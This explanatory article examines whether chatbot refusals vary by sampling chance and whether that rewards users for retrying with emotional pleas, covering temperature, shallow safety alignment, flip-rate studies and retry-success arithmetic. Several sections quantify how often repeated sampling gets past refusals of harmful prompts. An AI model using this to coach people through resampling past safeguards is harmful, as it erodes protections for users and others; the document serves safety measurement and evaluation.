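# Chatbot refusals that vary by chance, and whether they reward retrying with more emotion

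## Why a refusal can change on a second try, and what a reward schedule is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write a reply one small piece at a time and choose each piece partly by chance. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one try and compliance on the next. Compliance here means supplying what the user asked for, whether or not the chatbot should. If replies vary this way often enough, the pattern resembles a slot machine's payouts, and people may learn to keep trying and to plead as they do.

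Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for the full lyrics of a song, and it declines, citing copyright. She replies that the song is for a funeral the next morning and that she is desperate, and the chatbot prints the lyrics. The plea may have worked, and she will probably conclude that it did. But the chatbot might also have printed the lyrics if she had sent the original request again unchanged, and she can't tell from what is on her screen whether the plea made the difference.

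### How chance enters a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the model then runs again on the text with that token added. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice, then the probability of token $i$ is

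$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) gives 1 as the normal value of $T$ and notes that higher values produce a "softer" distribution, one that spreads probability more evenly. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives both this formula and the plain one without a temperature, which is the same as setting $T = 1$. Both papers are about training one network to imitate another, but the arithmetic is the same in a chatbot.

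Suppose a model can begin its reply with only two openings, a refusal with a score of 3 or an answer with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the answer comes up with probability $e^{1}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, about 12%, or one try in eight. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores double to 6 and 2, and the probability drops to about 1.8%, or one try in 56.

Lowering the temperature made the refusal more likely here only because the refusal had the higher score. If the answer had scored higher, the same change would have made the answer more likely, and if the scores had been equal, the odds would have stayed at 50% at any temperature. Temperature therefore affects how consistently a model responds, not how cautious it is.

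As $T$ approaches 0, the model should pick the top-scoring token every time. In practice some variation remains. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned developers in its documentation that even a temperature of 0.0 would not give fully deterministic results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that the decision changed at least once in 20 runs for 18 to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Some of those changes occurred at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes partly to rounding in the arithmetic of graphics processors and partly to mistakes by the AI judge that labelled the replies.

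Some models don't let developers lower the temperature to make refusals more consistent, and instead run at whatever temperature the maker chose. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer quoted an error message indicating that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. According to a table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models (models that write out a chain of thought before they answer) generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off.

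### Why the first few words can matter so much

A reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and for most of them a different draw changes only the phrasing. In the opening words, at least in older models, it can change whether the model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced base models, which have no safety training, to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for the Llama-2 base model, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for the Gemma-7B base model.

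Their explanation is that text which starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary writing long before safety training. Safety training can then work through a shortcut, doing little more than making those openings likely. Qi and colleagues compared the token probabilities of safety-trained and base models at each position and found a much larger gap over the first few tokens than later on. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls these openings "safety trigger tokens" and also treats them as a shortcut that steers the rest of the reply. On this account, one unlikely draw at the start can turn a whole reply from a refusal into an answer, much as in the two-option example.

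*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four reasoning models with openly available weights. A simple classifier could predict whether the final reply would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the token itself scored close to 0.5. So in these models, much of the decision is already in place when the first token appears, although the token itself reveals little about it.

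Ri and colleagues also cut the thinking off after its first fifth and generated eight final replies from each fragment. Replies from the same fragment mostly agreed. The measure of disagreement, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.2, roughly what a 95 to 5 split would produce. Chance may therefore affect the outcome early in the thinking, but this result doesn't prove it, because a prompt that a model refuses on every try would also score near zero, and an average over thousands of prompts mixes such cases with borderline ones.

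The compliance probability, $p$, is the chance that one draw (one reply sampled from the model for a given input) complies. This probability matters to the user, but where in the reply the chance comes in hardly does. A flip is a change of decision between draws for the same request. There are no flips when $p$ is 0 or 1, but at any value in between there will be some if the user tries often enough.

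### Four ways to try again

Because each input has its own $p$, retrying with the same input differs from retrying with a changed one. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services guidance for people who build chat interfaces, makes this distinction. When a user presses the regenerate button, the system removes every message from that reply onward and the model gets the same input again. A user who types "try again" has sent a new prompt, and the refusal stays in the conversation.

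| Way of trying again | What the model receives | What happens to $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerating | The same input, without the refusal | Nothing; this is a new draw at the same $p$ |
| Editing the prompt | New wording, without the refusal | The wording may change it |
| Replying in the same conversation | The request, the refusal and a new message | The refusal and the message may both change it |
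| Opening a new conversation | Only what the user types there | Nothing, if the refused request was a first message and the user repeats it exactly |

These distinctions are less clear in real products. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a regenerate icon that offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The system passes the user's choice to the model, so the last two options change the input. A new conversation can also include old messages. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) reports that "Branch in new chat" carries over the whole history up to the message the user picks. Editing may be unavailable. In the forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a ChatGPT user complains that sending a new message locks all the earlier ones. Anyone studying retries in a particular assistant has to find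 out what each button sends, because the label isn't enough to tell.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes from those that come from safety classifiers, which are separate checks that can stop a reply, and from errors that appear when an input fails validation. The account of token sampling above covers only refusals that the model writes. Anthropic tells developers that after a classifier refusal, sending the request to the same model again usually brings another refusal, and that continuing the conversation without removing or rephrasing the offending turn brings more refusals. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that developers can have a declined request sent automatically to a different model. If the second model answers, that shows a difference between the two models and is not evidence that either one's responses vary by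 chance.

The woman with the funeral replied in the same conversation, so three things changed at once: the model sampled a new response, and its input now included both her plea and the earlier refusal. If she had pressed regenerate instead and got the lyrics, chance alone would explain the change, provided the button sent the same input to the same model.

### What a reward schedule is

In psychology, reinforcement means that a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more. Extinction is the decline of a learned response once the reward stops. If the lever no longer delivers food, the rat eventually presses it less. A reward schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward, and three schedules matter here.

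- On a fixed-ratio schedule the reward comes after a set number of responses. Every fifth press brings food.
- On a variable-ratio schedule the number changes unpredictably around an average. Food comes after two presses, then nine, then four.
- On a random-ratio schedule every response has the same independent chance of a reward. Each press has a one-in-five chance of bringing food, whatever happened on the presses before it.

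*Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, a review of experiments on drug taking, gives the example of a "random ratio 20" schedule, in which each response has a 5% chance of a reward. In general, as *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* defines it, a chance of $q$ per response means one reward for every $1/q$ responses on average. Papers do not always distinguish "random ratio" from "variable ratio". *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, for instance, uses "variable ratio" for a schedule with a constant probability. If the experimenter of a variable-ratio schedule draws the required numbers of presses from a list whose largest entry is nine, a rat that has pressed eight times without food is certain to get food on the next press, whereas on a random-ratio schedule its chance would be the same as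 on any other press.

All of these differ from interval schedules, where a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so responding faster soon stops helping. On a ratio schedule, doubling the number of responses doubles the number of rewards on average.

Regenerating fits the random-ratio definition closely, with $q$ equal to $p$. At the 12% of the earlier example, the chatbot would comply about once every eight draws. The other ways of retrying fit less well, because each change of wording can change $p$. Unlike the rat, which keeps earning food at the same lever, the user has no reason to ask again once the lyrics are on the screen, and their next request will have its own $p$, which may be 0 or 1. People therefore learn from a mixture of schedules across all their requests, and requests that succeed at once give them no practice in retrying.

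### The hypothesis, link by link

The idea that random refusals teach people to escalate depends on five claims, all of which must be true. It sounds more certain than it is because it is easy to tell as a story. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

1. Refusals vary by chance. Larsen's figures support this for four small open models. It fails for an assistant whose $p$ sits at 0 or 1 for nearly everything its users ask, or whose refusals come mostly from classifiers. Measuring how often refusals change between tries tests the link, and calculating how often retrying succeeds shows whether the variation is large enough to reward anybody.

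2. People retry. They may instead give up, look the thing up elsewhere or switch to a rival product. Sampling a model cannot settle this, however many draws one takes. It takes observation of users, which belongs to the step of testing whether chatbot users learn to retry.

3. Retries carry more emotion. The term for this is emotional escalation: repeating a request with stronger expressions of distress, urgency, guilt or threat. The link fails if people mostly reword calmly, explain their purpose, or press regenerate, which adds no words of their own. The same tests with users have to check it, and they have to count escalation separately from retrying.

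4. Success strengthens that behaviour. A person might learn to retry, to plead, or both. If the plea did nothing and a lucky draw did everything, then learning to plead is accidental reinforcement, the strengthening of a behaviour by a reward that it did not cause. If the plea raised $p$, the user has learned something true about the assistant. Separating the effect of emotional wording from chance decides between these. Experiments on intermittent reward predict how strong the learning should be, and tests with chatbot users show whether it happens.

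5. Steadier refusals would weaken the behaviour. This relies on extinction, and it could fail because responses that earned a reward only sometimes often outlast those that earned one every time. It could also fail in a duller way. If pleading does raise $p$, an assistant with no randomness left in it might still refuse every calm request and grant every desperate one, and its users would have more reason to plead than before. The test is to make refusals less random and see whether retries and pleas decline.

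## Measuring how often refusals change between tries

The first claim, that refusals vary by chance, can be tested without users. A tester sends each request many times, labels the replies and estimates $p$ separately for each request. An average over all requests isn't enough, because the outcome of a retry depends on the $p$ for that particular request.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose which requests to test, and this choice largely determines the result. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to six commercial models. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8% of XSTest, an older collection of harmless questions that look dangerous, and 15.2 to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer collection of the same kind. Neither range applies to any particular assistant's users, so a team judging its own product should sample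 from the requests it actually receives. It can add more requests from areas where refusals are common if it reports them separately.

Next, the tester must keep the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the temperature and the length limit the same from draw to draw. These settings should also match what users get. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 runs through its web interface, but the same version gave a rating through the developer interface. Jordan sent no temperature or other sampling setting, so each model ran at its provider's default. With a length limit below 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text, because its reasoning used up the available tokens.

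Each draw then needs its own new conversation, and the tester should confirm that the replies are not stored copies. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran this check and found exactly 100 distinct samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. Identical wording doesn't prove that a reply is a copy. In a later experiment by Jordan, 23.3% of the pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol replies to the same input matched exactly, which Jordan takes as a sign that the model's default sampling involves little chance.

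Researchers then label each reply as refusal, partial or compliance, and record classifier blocks and technical errors separately. Searching for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply works badly. In Jordan's data, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judging the whole reply gave 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the search underestimated the rate, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%. Researchers therefore usually use another language model, called a judge, to label the replies, and check some of its labels by hand.

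The estimate of $p$ is the number of compliances divided by the number of draws. Two compliances in 20 draws give an estimate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions) runs from about 3% to 30%. Across that range, the average number of tries a user would need to get a compliance runs from over 30 down to about three.

### Why an average refusal rate is not enough

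Suppose two assistants each comply with 10% of the harmful requests they receive. Out of a hundred requests, the first always grants the same ten and refuses the other ninety. The second has a 10% chance of granting any request each time it is made. Their average refusal rates are the same, but retrying a refused request never works with the first assistant and eventually works with the second.

Counting flips separates the two. The chance that $n$ draws include both decisions is

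$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For the second assistant, the flip rate is 18% with two draws, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different flip rates if they use different numbers of draws, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without that number. The share of requests on which two draws disagree is easier to compare across studies, because its expected value doesn't change as the tester collects more draws.

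*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed across repeated runs at temperature 0. The averages barely moved because the changes in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other.

### What a run of refusals allows one to say

If all $n$ draws refuse, the estimate of $p$ is zero, but the true value may be higher. The chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out any $p$ that would make the run less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of

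$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It gives too high a value for very small samples but is good from about 20 draws.

| Draws, all of them refusals | $3/n$ | Exact upper limit for $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Four refusals in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model will always refuse. The two-option model in the earlier example, which complied on 12% of draws, would still refuse four times in a row 60% of the time. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents that repeats each task four times, similarly warns that zero failures or four failures out of four do not establish that an agent will always behave that way.

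*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 draws per prompt with 100, at temperature 0, for four models, including GPT-4o. For every model, fewer of the 90 prompts had no failures over 100 draws than over 3. Some drop was inevitable because more draws give more chances to fail. Broadwater also found that the estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 draws per prompt. This helps with planning, but 50 straight refusals would still allow a $p$ of almost 6%.

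All these limits assume the draws are independent. Broadwater warns that replies from a deployed system may be correlated, for instance because of temporary server conditions, which would make the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Spreading the draws over several days helps.

### Larsen's study of four open models

The 18 to 28% flip rates in the previous section come from Larsen's study, which tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, 491 from the public collection AdvBench and 385 from another, HarmBench. The prompts were plain requests, without the text attackers add to get around a model's training. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, all small by current standards at 7 to 12 billion parameters.

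Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 replies in total. A seed is the number that starts off the random choices, so a new seed normally gives a new draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as refusal, partial or compliance, and a prompt counted as flipping if its 20 labels were not all the same. The flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen 3.

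Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's replies that carry its most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{20}$$

The index equals 1 when all the labels agree and falls to about a third when they split evenly. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 compliances, for an index of 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

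That threshold is too low for studying retries. A prompt with 18 refusals and 2 compliances has an index of 0.9 and counts as stable, yet a user who kept asking would succeed about once in ten tries. A prompt with 18 compliances and 2 refusals has the same index, so researchers have to report $p$ as well.

The headline flip rates also combine results from four temperatures, but a finished product normally uses only one for a given user. Larsen's single-temperature figures, each based on five draws, are closer to what a user would see.

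| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 19.4% |

More than five tries would have revealed more changes between refusal and compliance. Compliance did not rise as responses became less consistent. It was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the text became less coherent, as Larsen suggests.

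Larsen recommends at least three draws per prompt, and more at higher temperatures, to find the prompt's most common label. For Llama at temperature 1.0, a single draw matched that label 90.3% of the time. Retrying a prompt that is usually refused works when the model gives the less common label, and measuring how often that happens takes many more draws. A prompt refused three times out of three could still have a chance of compliance, $p$, as high as 63%.

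### Copyright requests and self-harm requests

Instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword because they had no category labels. The paper does not say which model the category figures describe.

| Category | Prompts | Mean stability index | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
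| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

The model complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests. The woman who wanted song lyrics for a funeral was making this kind of request. If her request had a $p$ near that average, repeating it without any plea would have worked almost half the time.

The self-harm result is good evidence that the model responds consistently to the 15 prompts tested. With 20 replies per prompt, an index of 0.990 means that only about 3 of the 300 replies departed from the usual label for their prompt. The result is weaker evidence about self-harm requests in general. Even if the 15 prompts were a random sample of such requests, the 95% confidence limit would allow up to 18% of the rest to be unstable.

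It is weaker still as evidence about distressed users. The prompts were blunt, single-message requests from benchmarks of harmful behaviour, and Larsen found them by searching for explicit words. A person in distress may write at length, over several messages, and use none of those words. In the same data, prompts with obviously harmful words tended to be more stable and prompts of several sentences less stable, though Larsen treats both correlations as exploratory. Larsen's "refuse" label also covers both a flat refusal and a reply that steers the person towards safety, a difference that may matter more than any other to someone in distress. A model could therefore alternate between coldness and real support and still get a perfect score.

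### Errors that look like flips

An apparent flip may come from the judge's labelling. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models, and it agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Claude labelled 8.3% of these replies as compliance and Llama 5.6%, so the average estimate of $p$ is about 50% higher with Claude as the judge. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against treating this drop as the amount of judge error, because the replies on which judges disagree are often borderline ones that really do vary.

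A judge's instructions also affect the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of a judge's prompt on the same models' replies. The measured rate of harmful replies for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation across models came from rewording alone.

The same judge can even label identical replies differently. Larsen looked at prompts to which a model had given five identical replies at temperature 0, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama's replies and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5's. So at least 9 of the 81 flips counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 came from the judge's inconsistency. Claude ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed.

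This kind of error matters more as the number of draws grows. If a judge mislabelled 1% of replies at random, a prompt that the model always refuses would have an 18% chance of at least one false flip in 20 draws and a 63% chance in 100. Real mistakes cluster on borderline replies, so clear refusals would be mislabelled less often than this. Still, when a prompt has a single compliance among many refusals, a person should read that reply before anyone counts it.

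The flip rate depends on how partial replies are counted. Larsen's average over the four models was 24.9% with three labels (compliance, partial reply and refusal). It fell to 17.8% when partial replies counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. If compliance means supplying what the user asked for, 11.4% is the closest figure, and it is less than half of the three-label rate. But a partial reply may be rewarding enough to keep someone trying, so a study of learning should keep the partial label and report both versions. Broadwater's "failures" need similar care because they include gibberish, which doesn't reward the user and made up 6.1% of one model's replies.

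Finally, responses can vary even at temperature 0. Llama gave the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. This is partly due to the rounding mentioned earlier, whose effect depends on the order in which the numbers are added. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces that order to the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can determine which one scores higher. Users would encounter this variation, but it seldom changes whether the model refuses.

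In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0. Automatic scoring flagged 63 replies whose decision seemed to change with the batch, but a reviewer found only 17 real changes, for a corrected rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals in different words. This rate isn't directly comparable with Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0, because Kadadekar compared pairs of serving conditions, Larsen compared five seeds, and the models differed. Still, Larsen's figure probably includes many false flips, since Larsen did not check the labels by hand.

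### Production models in 2026

Larsen's models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants. The best figures on repeated tries with recent commercial models come from the preparatory stage of Jordan's study. Its main experiment tests whether a model is more likely to grant a smaller request after refusing a large one.

Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections once to each of six models, producing 45,984 replies. Two judges from companies other than the model's maker labelled every reply, and a prompt counted as refused only if both judges said so. Jordan then drew four new replies to each refused prompt in the harmless and controversial categories, leaving out the harmful ones. A reply counted only if the judges agreed on its label, and Jordan kept only prompts with at least three such replies. A prompt was "movable" if those replies included both a refusal and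 a non-refusal.

| Model | Refused prompts with enough agreed replies | Movable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 30 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 144 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 9 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 75 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 | 11.0% |

Across the six models, 400 of 3,941 prompts (about 10%) were movable. So chance still affects some refusals in recent commercial models, though most refused prompts showed no sign of it in four more tries.

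The 10% is uncertain, partly because Jordan's rule leaves out replies on which the judges disagreed, and these were often the borderline ones. Under other defensible rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule every model's share was between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises readers to treat the shares as orders of magnitude and not to rank the models by them.

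The definition also misses some prompts. If a model refused a prompt at first and then answered it four times out of four, its decision plainly changed, but the prompt isn't movable because the four later replies agree. A prompt with a $p$ of 10% would show both decisions in four draws only about a third of the time. A prompt can count as movable even if the user never gets what they asked for, because "not refused" includes partial answers and clarifying questions. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, chosen mostly from difficult cases. In 7 of the 8 disagreements with the judges, the judges saw a refusal or a partial reply where Jordan saw compliance, which suggests that the judges somewhat understate $p$.

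These figures exclude refusals by safety classifiers. Classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5 on 794 of the 7,664 prompts, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so Jordan's measurement left out about half of what a user would experience as refusal. According to Anthropic's guidance, quoted earlier, resending a request that a classifier stopped usually fails. Jordan also did not rerun the harmful prompts, so the 10% applies only to requests that a model arguably should have granted.

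In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sent four models 300 requests, each in three wordings. Decisions were consistent across the wordings for 87 to 89% of requests with two Claude models and for 75% with GPT-5.2. Each model received each wording only once, so the effect of chance can't be separated from that of phrasing. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that real ambiguity is rare. But three replies per request can only produce rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so that range would have been nearly empty whatever the models did.

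Repeated draws seem to be missing for the newest models. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of requests about software vulnerabilities, recorded one reply per request. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other models refused all 430 requests to demonstrate that a vulnerability could be exploited. By the 3/$n$ rule, the average $p$ over requests of this kind should be below about 0.7%. This limit applies only to the average, so a few requests could have a much higher $p$. If three of them had a $p$ of 50%, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three were refused.

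A team measuring its own assistant can do better with two rounds. The first might send 1,000 requests five times each. The second would send the requests with mixed results another 100 times each and estimate $p$ from those new draws alone, because a request chosen for its mixed results may have got them by chance. Jordan's movable prompts had a compliance rate of 42.3% in the draws used to select them and 23.1% when Jordan ran them again.

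To measure the assistant as a whole, adding requests helps more than adding draws per request. In Jordan's main experiment, increasing the draws per request from 1 to 10, with 60 requests, narrowed the margin of error for Opus 5 from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60, with 10 draws each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7.

The second round should also include a random sample of the requests the assistant refused all five times. Five refusals are compatible with a $p$ as high as 45%, and most assistants will have far more requests in this group than in the mixed one. If some of the sampled requests sometimes succeed, the team can scale the result up to the whole group.

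## Calculating how often retrying succeeds

Once a tester has estimated $p$ for a request, simple arithmetic gives the chance that a persistent user will get an answer. This calculation works well when the user regenerates one request. Across many different requests, retrying succeeds less often than the average $p$ suggests. When the refusal stays in the conversation, the calculation needs more than a single $p$.

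### Retrying one request

A user who makes $K$ tries fails only if every draw refuses, which has probability $(1-p)^K$ if the draws are independent. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$, the chance of getting an answer on a single try, is 20%, the chance of three refusals in a row is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the user has a 49% chance of an answer within three tries. If $p$ is 2%, the chance of an answer within three tries is 6%.

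Let $W$ be the average number of tries needed to succeed. The user always makes a first try. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the user is back at the start, needing another $W$ tries on average. So $W = 1 + (1-p)W$, which gives $W = 1/p$. The average is five tries when $p$ is 20% and fifty when $p$ is 2%.

| $p$ | Success within 3 tries | Success within 10 tries | Average tries needed | Tries for an even chance |
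|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 5 | 4 |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 50 | 35 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 100 | 69 |

The average number of tries is higher than the number needed for an even chance of an answer because a few unlucky users need very many. If $p$ were 20%, 11% of users would still have no answer after ten tries.

These formulas also show why regenerating one request is a random-ratio schedule. The first success comes on try $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, since the first $k-1$ tries must all end in refusal. The chance of reaching try $k$ is $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance that try $k$ succeeds once reached, which is $p$ for every $k$. A user who has just had ten refusals has the same chance on the next try as someone trying for the first time, and still needs $1/p$ more tries on average.

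Even when $p$ is very small, a request is likely to succeed if it can be retried enough times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a request with a $p$ of 1% has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries and a 98% chance within 400. Software can easily make 400 tries, but a person pressing a button will nearly always stop long before that, so the first few tries matter most for what users learn.

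### Why retrying pays less across different requests

Suppose an assistant never complies with 87% of the requests in some group and complies with each of the other 13% half the time. Out of 1,000 requests, 130 can succeed. On average, 65 of them succeed on the first try, a success rate of 6.5%. Of the 935 refused requests, only 65 can still succeed. A second try on all 935 yields 32.5 successes on average, or 3.5%. A third try on the remaining 902.5 yields about 16, or 1.8%.

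The $p$ of each request stays the same throughout. What changes is the group of requests that users are still retrying, because the ones that can succeed keep dropping out. If $p$ varies between requests, the chance that the next try succeeds after $k$ refusals is

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)^k}{\text{average of } (1-p)^k}$$

where both averages run over all the requests. Every additional refusal gives more weight to the requests with a low $p$, so the result falls as $k$ rises. It stays constant only if all the requests that can be refused have the same $p$.

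The average compliance rate isn't enough to calculate how fast the yield from retrying falls. Three assistants can each comply with 6.5% of first tries but differ widely in how often retries succeed.

| How $p$ varies between requests | First try | Second try, after a refusal | Third try, after two refusals | Success within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% for every request | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
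| 50% for 13% of requests, 0 for the rest | 6.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 11.4% |
| 100% for 6.5% of requests, 0 for the rest | 6.5% | 0 | 0 | 6.5% |

Putting the average $p$ into the formula for one request gives the top row, which is the most that retrying could yield at that average. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the formula doesn't generally work with an average over different requests.

The comparison with a slot machine is weakest here. A machine with fixed odds pays out as often after ten losses as after none, but a chatbot's refusal is evidence that retrying will fail too. In the mixed example, the chance that a request is one of the hopeless ones rises from 87% before the first try to 93% after one refusal and 98% after three. A user who understood this would give up on most requests quickly, although for a request that does have a $p$ of 50%, the fourth try is as likely to succeed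 as the first.

Retrying may still be worthwhile even if it rarely works. In the example, a first retry succeeds about once in 29 attempts. If each takes ten seconds, one success takes just under five minutes on average, which somebody who badly wants an answer might accept. A person who retries once after each of 20 refusals would have a 51% chance of at least one success. About half of such users would therefore have seen a retry work, even though more than 96% of their retries fail.

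A team can calculate the yield of a first retry for its own assistant from two draws per request. Two draws disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and in half of those cases the refusal comes first. Therefore

$$\text{yield of a first retry} = \frac{\text{share of requests on which two draws disagree}}{2 \times \text{refusal rate}}$$

In the mixed example, the two draws disagree on 6.5% of requests and the refusal rate is 93.5%, so the formula again gives 3.5%. The formula assumes that each reply is either a refusal or compliance. A team that labels partial replies separately should count successful second draws directly instead.

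Jordan's repeated draws allow a rough estimate for recent commercial models. About 10% of the refused prompts were movable, meaning that four new draws gave both refusals and answers, and the model complied with these prompts on 42.3% of the draws used to select them. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 4% of new tries on a refused prompt succeeded. The 23.1% from Jordan's rerun would be the wrong rate here, because it leaves out prompts that the model happened to refuse four times but would sometimes answer. The 4% estimate is probably somewhat low, because it leaves out prompts that the model answered all four times. It also excludes clearly harmful requests and refusals by classifiers, where retrying probably succeeds less often.

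### Larsen's median of two tries

Larsen's figures are much more encouraging for someone who retries, and more alarming for a developer. The median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two, and 69% of cases yielded compliance within five tries.

Those cases are a small and favourable selection. Four models and 876 prompts make 3,504 combinations, and Larsen calculated the wait only for the 454 in which at least one of the 20 replies complied. The other 3,050, or 87%, never complied, so their wait can't be estimated from the data. If 69% of the 454 would succeed within five tries, that is about 313 combinations, or 9% of the total.

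The selection also leaves out many prompts with long waits. A prompt with a $p$ of 2% needs 50 tries on average, but it has only a one in three chance of getting at least one compliant response in 20 draws, so two-thirds of such prompts would be missing from the 454. If Larsen estimated each wait in the usual way, by dividing the 20 draws by the number that complied, no wait in the calculation could be longer than 20 tries.

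A median of two also doesn't mean that one retry after a refusal usually works. The expected number includes the first try, and a median of two implies that in about half of the 454 combinations the model complied at least half the time. Many users making those requests would get an answer at once. Users who see a refusal are more often asking for something with a lower $p$. Like the headline flip rates, these figures mix four temperatures.

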